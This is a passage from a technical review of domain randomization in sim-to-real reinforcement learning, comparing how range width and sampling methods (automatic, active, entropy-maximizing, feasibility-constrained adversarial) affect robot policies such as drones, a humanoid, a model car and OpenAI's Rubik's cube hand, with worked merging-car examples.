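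As the friction range widened, laps tended to get slower and the off-track error to shrink. Policies trained with all the parameters varied had longer lap times than the friction-only ones and also left the track more. Friction is the parameter that changes from day to day on this track, with temperature and dust. The team had estimated the others from 36 minutes of recorded driving, and varying them as well apparently made the task harder without preparing the policy for anything it would encounter.

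The selected policy was trained with only friction randomized, at 2 percent. It averaged 5.77 seconds a lap, compared with 5.80 for model predictive control, which recomputes a short plan at every step, and 5.94 for an expert human driver. A policy trained without a model of the steering and motor delays averaged 6.79 seconds. Omitting that model therefore added about a second a lap, while the selected policy, the planner and the human differed by less than 0.2 seconds. This supports Lee's recommendation for precise tasks to identify the important dynamics first and then randomize the remaining uncertainty.

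*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), a study of a small research drone, also found that some parameters need wider ranges than others. With little or no randomization, the drone still flew level and stable but held its height less accurately, probably because the model's mass and thrust were slightly off. Very wide ranges degraded its control significantly. The paper recommends randomizing mass, inertia, the motor model, and thrust and torque scaling by 10 to 20 percent, and suggests that a controller meant mainly to hold the drone's attitude may need less randomization or none.

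### Results that do not fit a simple rule

Wider ranges do not always reduce performance, so the narrowest range that survives the transfer is not necessarily the best choice. One counterexample is the humanoid robot TOCABI, which is 1.8 meters tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for it with three sets of ranges. The error in the last column is the root-mean-square difference between the commanded and actual forward speed.

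| Ranges | Mass and friction | Motor torque constant | Delay | Forward speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | ±10% | 0–5 ms | 0.345 |
| Intermediate | ±40% | ±20% | 0–10 ms | 0.201 |
| Wide | ±60% | ±30% | 0–15 ms | 0.265 |

The wide ranges did better than the narrow ones, and the intermediate ranges did best. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly depended on the width. The team trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and appears to have measured these errors in another, MuJoCo, so even the nominal robot behaved somewhat differently in the test than in training. The drone results show the same pattern in real flight. Policies trained without randomization fail, those trained with some do best, and those trained with more fly slower. The best width differs between the two machines and probably depends on how far the test departs from the training model.

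The intermediate ranges are a doubtful standard of good walking, because in a separate test in the humanoid study, policies trained with them averaged only 0.42 meters per second when the command was 0.8. An average shortfall of 0.38 is too large to be consistent with a root-mean-square error of 0.201, so the two tests must have differed. The study is mainly about an alternative to parameter randomization, in which small neural networks with random weights disturb the joint torques of half the simulated robots during training. Policies trained this way averaged 0.83 meters per second in the same test. On a soft gym mat, they kept the real robot upright in every trial, while every policy trained with ordinary randomization fell. Cha and colleagues were testing their own method, but the result suggests that training with a suitable kind of variation can produce robustness without reducing speed.

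Training on a range that includes the test conditions does not guarantee better performance either. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* compares five levels of coverage and three training algorithms on 18 simulated tasks. It tests controllers both around nominal values and under shifted conditions, in which mass, for example, is 15 to 30 percent above or below nominal. The narrow training range stops at 15 percent, so it excludes the shifted conditions, while the two widest ranges include them. Yet these did not consistently outperform the narrower ranges. On a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, the narrow range did well even under the shifted conditions. Performance neither rose nor fell steadily with coverage.

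That study reports only the best of several training runs, all in simulation, so it is better evidence of what each width can achieve than of what a designer should expect. It compared proximal policy optimization with two other algorithms, and all three responded to randomization in much the same way. This makes it less likely that the results for the drone, the Laikago, the model car and the humanoid, which all learned through proximal policy optimization, arose because that algorithm handles variety badly.

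*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained with and without randomization performed about equally in simulation, and that those trained without it were slightly slower on average. The randomization covered few parameters, but over wide ranges. It included the bicycle's motion at the start of an episode, and according to the paper, this helped the policy discover stable riding almost at once. Variation that helps a policy learn could offset some of the performance lost to variation that makes the task harder.

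The Delft drones also include an exception. The general policy had to handle both craft and everything in between, yet it flew the 5-inch craft at 7.8 meters per second, faster than the 7.0 of the policy trained with a 30 percent range around that craft. In simulation, it was faster on both craft. Ferede and colleagues do not explain this, but the reason may be how they drew the parameters. For the single-craft policies, each motor's effectiveness seems to have had its own random factor. At 30 percent, one motor could be almost twice as effective as another, and the craft would then tilt when all four received the same command. For the general policy, the team drew one roll value between 200 and 800 for the whole craft and let each motor differ from it by at most 50. They did the same for pitch. The general policy was therefore trained on a much wider variety of craft, but each craft was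 fairly well balanced.

If this is the reason, a figure such as "30 percent" describes a range poorly, because drawing parameters independently can create difficulties that can't be seen from any single parameter's range. The difference could also be due to luck in training. A simple test would be to retrain the 30 percent policy with one shared factor for all four motors and see whether its speed recovers.

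### Whether memory removes the cost

Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute their slower laps to the policy's lack of memory. Without a record of earlier states, the policy cannot identify which version of the car it is driving, so it has to drive in a way that is feasible for all of them. This is consistent with the one-variable calculation, where one remembered step was enough to identify b. The car's policy does receive its own last commands and the measured steering angle and wheel speed, but no earlier position or velocity, so it cannot compare the car's motion before and after a command. The team did not train a policy with memory, so the explanation is untested on their car.

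Ferede and colleagues tested whether extra inputs improved the policy's performance on the simulated drones. Some versions received the policy's last one, two or three actions or its last one, two or three states, in some cases spaced a tenth of a second apart. Other versions received the simulated drone's true parameters, either exactly or with 10 or 20 percent noise. They ran each version 1,000 times. None showed a clear improvement, and they left the extra inputs out of the policies that flew.

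Supplying the true parameters makes this a severe test. If the parameters stay fixed during a run, memory can reveal at most their values, and a policy that already has those values learns nothing more about them by remembering. So either knowing the parameters helps little in this task, or training failed to teach the policy to use them.

The simulation results favor the second possibility. On the 5-inch craft, the specialist earned 99 points and the general policy 77. On the 3-inch craft, the scores were 79 and 65. A policy that knew the parameters could in principle fly each craft as well as its specialist, gaining at least 22 points on the first and 14 on the second. So a better policy must have existed, provided the network was large enough to represent it. The team had chosen the network's size before adding the new inputs, and they trained every version for the same 100 million steps.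 They call the result unexpected and suggest longer training, different training settings or another way of presenting the parameters.

The difficulty of learning could reconcile the two accounts. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* points out that a wide range makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice in each part of the range. A wide range would then hurt performance in two ways. First, the policy doesn't know which system it is facing, a problem that memory can remove. Second, the policy has to learn good behavior for many systems with limited practice. Memory can make this second problem worse, since the policy must also learn what the history means. The car's policy may have suffered mainly from the first problem and the drone's mainly from the second.

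The humanoid results are consistent with this but do not settle it. The policies had a recurrent network that condensed past observations into 24 numbers and was explicitly trained to reconstruct quantities the robot cannot measure, such as its true velocity. They also trained on almost a billion samples, about ten times as many as the drones. Policies trained on wide ranges still performed worse than those trained on intermediate ones. Memory evidently did not remove all of the performance loss, but Cha and colleagues trained no version without it, so how much it removed is unknown.

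Advance knowledge may also help the car more than the drone. A driver has to assume some level of grip when braking before a corner and learns that the assumption was wrong only when the car slides, so a memory of earlier corners would help a great deal. The drone's policy updates its commands 1,000 times a second in flight, so feedback can correct for a slightly weak motor soon after the drone begins to drift. But the drone must also slow down in time for a turn, so the difference is one of degree.

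Training the drone policies several times longer, with and without the true parameters as inputs, would separate these explanations. If the general policy comes close to the specialists only when it receives the parameters, the gap that remains without them comes from missing information, and a good memory should remove much of it. If it comes close without them, it mainly needed more training. For the car, a useful test would be to train a policy over the same ranges with a few past states among its inputs. Neither team reports these experiments. The robot hand in the next section has a policy with memory, but it faced a different task.

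## A robot hand trained with automatically widening ranges

In the experiments on drones, legged robots and model cars, people chose the ranges before training began. Automatic domain randomization leaves the choice to a rule. The ranges start at a single point and widen for as long as the policy performs well enough at their edges. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced the method at OpenAI. (*Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes a different method with the same initials.)

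The robot was a five-fingered hand with 20 powered joints. In one task, it had to turn a block to within about 23 degrees of a target orientation, and then it received a new target. In the other, it had to solve a Rubik's cube through quarter turns of the top face and flips that brought another face to the top. Existing software worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy only had to carry them out. An episode ended when the hand dropped the object, spent too long on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. The policy was a recurrent neural network, which has memory because it carries an internal state from one step to the next. It trained only in simulation.

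### The rule for widening

Each parameter starts at a value that the team calibrated on the real robot, so its range at first has no width. The following steps then repeat throughout training:

1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the upper or lower end of its range. Draw all the others from within their current ranges.
2. Run the policy for one episode and store the number of targets it reaches under that end of the range.
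3. Once that end has 240 results, average them and clear the store.
4. If the average is 20 or more, move that end outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it in place.

About half of the episodes test an end of a range in this way. The rest draw every parameter from within its range, and the policy trains on both kinds.

The step of 0.02 applies to an internal scale that the simulator converts into physical units. One step changes the block's size by 0.3 percent. Widening a range to one unit on the internal scale takes at least 50 steps, and therefore at least 12,000 test episodes for that parameter alone. By the end of training, the block's size ranged from 4.6 to 6.4 centimeters, and gravity from 6 to 14 meters per second squared.

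Akkaya and colleagues summarize the width of all d ranges by their entropy,

> (1/d) · Σ ln(upper end − lower end),

in nats per dimension. A value of 0 means that the ranges have a geometric mean width of 1 on the internal scale, and doubling every range adds 0.69. The number depends on the choice of scale and does not show which parameters vary most.

An average of 20 targets is a lenient standard. A policy that reaches all 50 targets in two episodes out of five and drops the block immediately in the other three would meet it. The rule also sets only one parameter at a time to an extreme value, so it rarely tests combinations of extremes.

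One of the randomized elements, a small neural network, acts somewhat like a counterpart. It receives the positions of the fingertips and the cube, and its outputs disturb the hand's movements and push on the cube. The team gave this network new random weights in every episode, and the widening rule adjusted how strongly it could interfere. In simulation, policies trained this way transferred better than policies trained against networks that had learned to oppose them. Akkaya and colleagues believe the random networks helped more because they were more diverse.

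### Results on the real hand

The team tested each block-turning policy ten times on the real hand. The simulation results come from 500 trials with manually chosen ranges, and the numbers after ± are standard errors.

| Ranges and training time | Width (nats per dimension) | Targets in simulation | Targets on the real hand | Seconds per target on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 31.7 |
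| Automatic, 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 67.5 |
| Automatic, 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 29.5 |
| Automatic, 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Automatic, extended training (XL) | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Automatic, extended training (XXL) | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 5.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the manual and automatic policies that both trained for 13.8 days with the same network, settings and computing power. They did about equally well in simulation, but the automatic one reached almost five times as many targets on the real hand. The difference is nearly three standard errors.

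The manual ranges may have failed partly because they covered the wrong values, not just because they were narrow. They came from an earlier project, and the team had since changed both the hand and the simulator without retuning them. A policy from that project had once averaged 18.8 targets but reached only 4.0 on the changed hand. Retuning the ranges might therefore have helped without making them any wider.

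Among the automatic policies, those trained for longer also had wider ranges. The policies from 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days of training are snapshots of a single run. The XL and XXL policies trained for longer and with more computing power. The team also reports changing the network, simulator and training settings during the months it spent on its best policies.

The Rubik's cube results show the problem more clearly. After about two weeks of training, the manual policy averaged 1.8 successful moves and the automatic one 3.8. Two policies that trained for months averaged 17.8 ± 4.2 and 26.8 ± 4.9. The widths of their training ranges were 0.467 and 0.479 nats per dimension. That is a difference of about 1 percent in the average range, which can hardly account for nine extra moves, though further training or chance could. The better policy completed all 43 moves of a full scramble in two of its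 ten trials, using a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 moves and never finished the scramble.

An experiment in simulation separated the effect of the final width from the effect of widening gradually. Akkaya and colleagues fixed the ranges at four of the widths that the automatic run had reached, then trained new policies from scratch for the same length of time. Policies with wider fixed ranges took longer to learn, and the run with growing ranges learned faster than all of them. Gradual widening thus helps a policy learn a broad range. Isolating the effect of width on the real hand would require a different experiment, in which a policy trains on narrow ranges for as long as the XXL policy did.

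Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, also found that wide fixed ranges can prevent learning. Their robot arm had to push a box to within 3 centimeters of a target, and they randomized 17 parameters. In 30 trials on the real arm, policies trained on the full ranges from the start never succeeded. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization succeeded in 27 percent of trials and their own method, DORAEMON, in 60 percent. They attribute the difference mostly to OpenAI's method using data inefficiently, since each test episode can adjust only one end of one range. Seventeen ranges have 34 ends, so at OpenAI's setting of 240 episodes per end, moving each end once takes 8,160 test episodes.

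Wider ranges did not make the hand much slower. Between the 13.8-day policy and the XXL policy, the average range grew by about 31 percent and the time per target by about 16 percent. The much longer times of the weaker policies probably include time spent stuck on targets they never reached. Without a specialist trained for this hand and block, we can't tell how fast the hand could have been.

### Evidence that the policy inferred its conditions

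To test whether the policy adapted to its conditions during a trial, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4. To check whether flips sped up only because the cube had settled into a better position after a random start, the team erased the policy's internal state after the tenth and thirtieth flips and left the hand and cube as they were. The flips immediately slowed, then sped up again.

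In other trials, the team kept the policy's memory and changed the simulated physics. This caused more failures than erasing the memory, so outdated information was apparently worse than none, as it was in the one-variable calculation. The policy also adapted slowly when a random joint stopped working partway through a trial. It failed less often as the trial went on, but never did as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start.

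The team also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than chance at the start of a trial, but their accuracy soon passed 80 percent. Accuracy reached only 50 to 60 percent for the cube's mass, perhaps because mass matters less for the task.

Accuracy on the block's size after 4.8 seconds was 68 percent for the policy with the narrowest ranges and 83 percent for the XL policy. Akkaya and colleagues take this as a sign that diverse training produces better inference. But the XL policy had also trained for longer. And if they tested each policy over its own range of sizes, the wider range contained bigger differences, which are easier to detect.

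The test of erasing the internal state still shows that a policy used its memory to act faster, which the drone experiments could not show. The test does not show how much of that memory concerned the physics and how much concerned the cube's current motion.

### How the success threshold affects caution

OpenAI's rule depends on how many targets a policy reaches and hardly at all on how long it takes to reach them. In training, the hand had 400 steps to reach each block orientation, or 32 seconds at the nominal step length. The XXL policy needed about 5 seconds per orientation on the real hand, so the ranges could still have widened for a policy six times slower.

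Training did favor speed, because it discounted future rewards by 0.2 percent per step. The 5-point bonus for reaching a target was worth about 4.4 points if the target was 5 seconds away and 2.4 if it was 30 seconds away. But the rule would keep widening the ranges even if that made the policy slower.

Tiboni and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off directly. Their method, DORAEMON, makes the ranges as diverse as it can while the policy succeeds in at least a chosen share of episodes, which they set at half. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, they defined success as a return above 1,400, 1,600 or 1,800. In each case, the ranges widened and the median return fell about as far as the threshold allowed. The threshold therefore determined how much performance the policy lost, although its stated purpose was only to define success.

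Recent projects still make widening depend on success. *DexFormer* (2026) increases sensor noise and variation in gravity as a grasping policy improves. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) waits for a sufficient success rate before it starts widening, because large variations can make training diverge. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies DORAEMON to laser control, again with a success rate of 50 percent. To compare methods, *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) sets the upper threshold of OpenAI's rule equal to the task's success threshold and searches for the best lower threshold, between 10 and 90 percent of the upper one. But the upper threshold has more influence on caution, because it determines when the ranges widen.

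Comparing policies at different widths can also mislead, since one may score higher only because its ranges stayed narrow. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) avoids this by fixing the width at −0.5 nats per dimension for every method it tests on a simulated hand that turns a cube. It scores methods by the number of consecutive successes, and the best method reached 12.3.

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) also report speed in *ADEPT*. At NVIDIA, they trained two robot arms with many-jointed hands, raising the difficulty by one of 50 increments each time the recent success rate exceeded 40 percent. Gravity, for example, began at zero and rose to its normal strength. At the final level, the two robots succeeded in 73 and 64 percent of simulated episodes. After further training on specific tasks, such as inserting a peg, the robots needed 5 to 10 seconds per task, compared with 20 to 70 seconds for a two-fingered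 gripper that relied on external fixtures. Automatic widening therefore does not rule out fast movement, but a hand that can turn a peg between its fingers also has fewer steps to perform. The comparison does not show how fast the same hands would be after training on narrower ranges.

### The same rule applied to a driver's following gap

The following analysis uses invented numbers and is not a result from these papers. A car waits at the end of an on-ramp. In any one run, all drivers on the main road prefer the same time gap T, and the time between one car and the next is T plus a random extra time, exponentially distributed with an average of 1 second. The merging car needs a gap of T + 1 seconds to avoid making anyone brake.

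Its policy has no memory and cannot tell what T is. If training penalizes braking heavily enough, the policy will wait for a gap that suits the most demanding drivers in its range. Call their time gap M. The policy then accepts only gaps of at least M + 1 seconds. In ordinary traffic, where T = 1, a fraction e^(−M) of the gaps is long enough. If the car arrives just as another vehicle passes, its average wait is

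> 2e^M − M − 2 seconds.

That is 2.4 seconds for M = 1, 10.8 seconds for M = 2 and 35 seconds for M = 3. The car eventually merges however large M becomes, and nobody has to brake. If the score counts only successful merges, it stays at 100 percent and the rule keeps raising M.

In the next table, the score also includes the wait. M rises in steps of 0.1 second, and the lower end of the range stays at T = 1.

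| Condition for raising M | Highest M that passes | Average wait in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges without making anyone brake | No limit | No limit |
| Average wait of at most 10 seconds, tested at T = M | 5.4 | 435 seconds |
| Average wait of at most 10 seconds, tested at T = 1 | 1.9 | 9.5 seconds |
| At most 5 seconds slower than a specialist, tested at T = M | No limit | No limit |
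| At most 5 seconds slower than a specialist, tested at T = 1 | 1.7 | 7.2 seconds |

OpenAI's rule tests the upper end of the range at T = M, where this policy behaves exactly like a specialist. The policy's caution adds waiting time only among drivers with shorter gaps, so a test at the upper end doesn't detect the delay. In his lecture notes, Lee recommends measuring nominal performance as well as performance on held-out conditions. In this example, a nominal test reduces the wait from more than seven minutes to less than ten seconds.

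At T = 6, even a specialist waits 11 seconds on average, so a 10-second time limit would reject a policy that isn't timid. Measuring the loss against a specialist avoids this problem but requires training a specialist for every condition tested.

Adding a time limit to OpenAI's rule could even move the wrong end of the range, because the rule adjusts only the end it has just tested. Once M has passed 1.9, merges at T = 1 take too long. If those results are bad enough, the rule raises the lower end while M continues to grow. The range then shifts toward drivers who keep long gaps and excludes ordinary drivers. A designer could prevent this by testing the nominal condition separately and stopping all widening when performance there falls too far.

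Testing only the nominal condition would not always be enough. In the one-variable calculation, where the controller was slowest at the ends of the range, a time limit of five steps at the ends would stop the widening at about r = 2.1, and without a time limit the widening would never stop.

Memory would help the merging car too. Every gap is at least T seconds long, so the shortest gap seen so far gives an upper bound on T. After five gaps, that bound is on average only 0.2 seconds too high. The policy could then accept shorter gaps in ordinary traffic even if M were large. This works only while drivers keep the same T. If a driver closed up on seeing a car waiting to merge, the estimate would be wrong when the policy had to use it.

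## Active domain randomization and other ways to choose training conditions

OpenAI's rule sets how far each range extends. A designer can also fix the ranges and vary how often training samples each part of them. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues do this in *Active Domain Randomization*, using a second learner to search for the conditions that need more practice. Their first example is a simulated lunar lander whose main engine strength, 13 by default, varies from 8 to 20. Weak engines make landing harder, and below about 7.5 it becomes impossible. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11, a quarter of the range, did better over the whole range than one trained on uniform draws from 8 to 20.

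The team could pick out the hard engines by hand because only one parameter varied. With eight interacting parameters, or with counterparts that react, a designer rarely knows in advance which conditions are hard, so the second learner has to find them.

### How active domain randomization works

The method needs a reference simulation, which uses the default parameters, and a permitted range for each parameter. It then repeats these steps:

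1. Ten or fifteen small networks, called particles, each propose a setting of the parameters.
2. The policy runs an episode in each proposed setting and a matching one in the reference simulation.
3. Another network, the discriminator, estimates from the states and actions in an episode how likely it is to have come from a proposed setting and not from the reference.
4. Each particle receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward.
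5. The policy trains on the proposed episodes only, using the ordinary reward for its task. The particles and the discriminator then update too.

If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two kinds of episode, it gives a probability of one half and the particle's reward is −0.69. If it gives a probability of one, the reward is 0, the highest possible. The update also pushes the particles apart so that they do not all propose the same setting.

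As the policy masters a difficult setting, its episodes there should come to resemble the reference episodes. The reward for proposing that setting then falls, and the particles move on. With the lander, the particles sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy mastered them at about 800,000 steps, and then turned to weak ones. After a million steps, the policy did nearly as well as the one trained on strengths from 8 to 11. The policy trained on uniform draws still failed with weak engines.

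In a second task, a simulated arm pushed a puck to a target. Training covered puck friction and damping from 0.67 to 1 times their defaults, and the test used values from 0.5 to 0.67, where the puck slides further. The puck slid in only a quarter of the training conditions. Active sampling favored the hardest of these and beat uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions. Under uniform sampling, the policy lost good behavior it had learned early in training. The team then transferred five policies from each method to a small real robot arm and gave each policy 25 random goals per setting. The actively trained policies did at least as well as the others, and their results varied less.

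When the team reused the finished particles to train a new lander policy from scratch, the policy coped even better with the full range of engines but was slower to learn to land with the default engine, the nominal case.

### When a difference in behavior teaches nothing

The particles earn reward for finding a difference, whether or not the policy can do anything about it. In an early version of the lander experiment, engine strength ranged from 6 to 20. Uniform sampling would have drawn strengths below 8, where the lander almost always hits the ground too fast, in about a seventh of episodes. The particles concentrated on these weak engines, and the policies degenerated. Mehta and colleagues inspected the simulation and raised the lower limit. They count this as an advantage of their method, because the lopsided sampling revealed a flaw in the range before anyone tried the policy on a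 robot. But the designer still has to recognize the flaw, which is easier when the range covers engine strength than when it covers another driver's behavior.

The following example uses invented returns. A merging car draws level with one neighbor on the main road and doesn't know how aggressive the neighbor is. The car can try to merge ahead of the neighbor, try to merge behind it, or stop on the ramp. A blocking neighbor matches the car's speed to stay alongside, whatever the car does.

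| Neighbor | Press ahead | Slot in behind | Stop on the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Aggressive | −10 | 4 | 0 |
| Blocking | −20 | −5 | 0 |

Suppose the ordinary neighbor is the reference. Training can't make an episode with a blocker look like an ordinary merge, so the reward for proposing blockers stays near its maximum. If the other three types share the remaining episodes equally, stopping on the ramp becomes the best policy once blockers make up more than half of the training episodes.

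The particles also get a reward for yielding neighbors, although the car already merges easily in front of them. A good policy should behave differently toward different drivers, so the difference does not disappear as the policy improves. The problem is worse because the car's observations include the neighbor's position and speed, so a discriminator that receives them can recognize an unusual driver even if the car does nothing. If the car is so cautious that it stops for every driver, its own actions give the discriminator nothing to detect.

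Researchers who train partners for cooperative tasks have met a similar problem, which they call sabotage. To prepare a policy for unfamiliar partners, they train partners to work well with their own kind and badly with others. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes a test in which the episode ended when an agent crossed a boundary. A partner could lower the joint score by crossing it as soon as it met a stranger, without having learned a different way to do the task. The test compared three methods, with eight agents each, and found sabotage to differing degrees. According to *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), one earlier remedy failed to prevent sabotage in the paper's environments.

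### The widest distribution that keeps success high

DORAEMON, the entropy-maximization method of Tiboni and colleagues, widens the training distribution only while the policy's success rate stays at or above a chosen level α. This limits how much of training impossible counterparts can take up. The method estimates success under a slightly wider distribution by reweighting recent training episodes instead of running new ones, and each update can change the distribution only a little. If success falls below α, the method moves to a nearby distribution with a higher estimated success rate.

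Tiboni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cart that has to hold its position on a frictionless slope. If the cart's maximum force is half its weight, no policy can hold it on slopes steeper than 30 degrees. Suppose slopes are drawn uniformly from −w to w degrees and the policy holds the cart on every slope where that is possible. Its success rate is then 30/w when w is above 30. If the range widens until the success rate falls to α, w reaches about 33 degrees for α = 0.9 and 60 degrees for α = 0.5, where half of the episodes are impossible. In the team's own version, which used a different family of distributions, policies mastered the full feasible range whatever α was. But on a simulated walker and a simulated swimmer, performance declined late in training, and the team thinks harder or impossible conditions were the likely cause.

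Suppose success in the merging example means merging without a collision. A policy that slots in behind succeeds with every type except blockers. At α = 0.5, the method can give all four types equal shares, and slotting in behind is still the best policy, with an average return of 2.5. At α = 0.9, blockers can make up at most a tenth of the episodes, and the average return rises to 4. The method therefore reduces the blockers' share but does not exclude them. Because α applies to all drivers together, the policy could also reach 50 percent success by pressing ahead and failing with both aggressive and blocking neighbors, and only the task reward discourages this.

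An older rule moves training away from hopeless conditions more directly. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, shift sampling toward conditions where the policy earns a high return, and add a penalty that keeps the distribution from shrinking to a few easy cases. For a simulated hopping robot, the rule narrowed the range of torso sizes from between −0.1 and 0.2 to between 0.0015 and 0.09, which closely matched the range where training from scratch could find a working policy. Seven repetitions gave similar limits. But the rule narrowed the range of foot friction from between −3 and 10 to between −3 and 3, so it kept negative values that are solvable in simulation but that no real floor has. Applied to neighboring drivers, the same rule would favor those who yield, since they give the highest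 returns, and the car would get less practice with aggressive ones.

### Hard conditions that some policy can handle

In adversarial training, an adversary chooses the conditions that lower the policy's return the most, and the policy learns to maximize its return under them. In the merging example, the adversary would always choose the blocker, and the car would learn to stop on the ramp.

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, prevent this by penalizing the adversary for choosing infeasible conditions. They call a condition feasible if some policy, trained for that condition alone, can earn a return of at least λ. In each round, they train a new policy against the current mix of conditions, add three new conditions at random, and train a specialist on each new condition to check whether it is feasible.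 They then solve for an equilibrium, which is a mix of policies and a mix of conditions such that neither side can gain by changing its mix alone.

In one of Lanier and colleagues' tests, an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava has 20 steps to find a goal it cannot see. It loses 1 point per step and 15 points for stepping into lava, which also ends the episode. The adversary may hide the goal in the lava, and under ordinary adversarial training it always did, so the agent learned to jump in immediately rather than lose points searching. Uniform randomization produced the same behavior because most of the possible goals were in lava. Lanier and colleagues set λ at −10, which excluded those goals, and their agent learned to search the platform. Training on regret, the loss relative to a specialist, produced mostly reachable goals but still gave a lower worst-case return than their method.

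They also tested three simulated walking robots under random pushes, with three values of λ for each. Their method gave good worst-case results for every combination, while uniform randomization and regret did so only for some.

The choice of λ determines how cautious the merging car becomes. If λ is 3, the blocker is infeasible because the best possible return against it is 0. The adversary then chooses the aggressive neighbor, and the car learns to slot in behind. If λ is 5, the aggressive neighbor is also infeasible, because the car can earn at most 4 against it. The car then learns to press ahead and is unprepared for an aggressive neighbor. At least with these returns, minimizing the largest regret would teach the car to slot in behind without needing a threshold.

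Checking feasibility requires a specialist for every condition, and a poorly trained specialist would make a hard but manageable neighbor look impossible, so the policy would never practice with it. The check also tests each condition separately, but the policy has to handle all of them without knowing which it faces. The check would accept both versions of the earlier linear example with an unknown direction of control, although no linear controller works for both.

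Feasible neighbors may also be ones that nobody ever meets. Researchers who generate dangerous traffic to test finished driving systems have proposed several remedies:

- *SaFeR* (2026) estimates from which situations the tested car could still avoid a crash, because earlier methods often created collisions that were physically unavoidable.
- *KG-ASG* (2026) rejects scenarios in which an attacking vehicle breaks traffic rules or accelerates implausibly, and allows at most one attacker to hit the tested car.
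- *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) keeps the attacker close to recorded human driving. All of its collisions fell into natural categories, while a purely adversarial baseline produced more counterintuitive ones.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) similarly restricts the partners used in training. An adversary searches for partners that do much better with each other than with the policy, but it can choose only partners produced by a generative model of cooperative behavior. This should prevent sabotage as long as the model doesn't produce saboteurs, but the policy never practices with partners the model can't produce.

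### How the designer expresses the range

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found that where a randomization range lies can matter as much as how wide it is. They trained policies for three simulated robots with no randomization, with uniform randomization, or against adversaries that add small disturbances to the motor commands. The next table gives the ranges as multiples of the default values, and the rewards as averages over ten training runs, tested across the same ranges.

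| Robot | Friction | Mass | No randomization | Uniform randomization | Best group of adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.7–1.3 | 0.7–1.3 | 1,182 | 2,662 | 2,039 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 0.5–1.5 | 5,659 | 3,864 | 6,323 |
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 0.5–1.5 | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,438 |

The randomized Half-Cheetah policy trained on the same conditions it was tested on, yet it scored 32 percent less than a policy trained only on the default values. It did better at the lowest friction but much worse elsewhere. When the team changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, uniform randomization gave the best results. The new range is wider (1.0 compared with 0.8), but its ends differ by a factor of 3 instead of 9, and it includes the default value, which the old range left out. The experiment does not show which of these changes mattered. The Ant trained on the 0.1–0.9 range without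 harm, so the effect also depends on the robot.

A driver's aggressiveness has no natural unit, which makes the choice of scale harder. Suppose a designer lets drivers' time gaps range from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. If the gaps are uniformly distributed, half of the drivers keep less than 1 second. If the designer instead defines aggressiveness as 1 divided by the gap and makes that uniform over the same range of drivers, three quarters keep less than 1 second, so the car trains among more aggressive traffic. Maximizing entropy does not avoid this choice, because the distribution with the most entropy on one scale does not have the most on the other.

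The same study compared single adversaries with groups. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops. In their tests, policies trained against one adversary did well against it but poorly against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against three were more robust. On the hopper, robustness improved with up to three adversaries and then generally declined. A merging car trained against one hostile neighbor could likewise learn a response that works only against that neighbor.

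### Fitting the distribution to recorded data

A designer who has recordings of the real system can use them to choose the distribution. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze a method that does this before training begins. The recordings consist of transitions, each containing a state s, the controller's action a and the next state s′. The method fits a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters ξ by choosing its center and spread to

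> maximize the sum of log E[P(s′ | s, a, ξ)] over all recorded transitions,

where E averages over draws of ξ from the fitted distribution. The policy then trains on draws from that distribution.

Their main theorem states that, as the data grow, the fitted distribution converges in probability to a single point at the true parameters. Under an additional smoothness condition, it converges with probability 1. The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

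- The simulator can reproduce the real system exactly for some value of ξ.
- Its transition probabilities are bounded and change continuously with ξ, and the search is confined to a bounded region.
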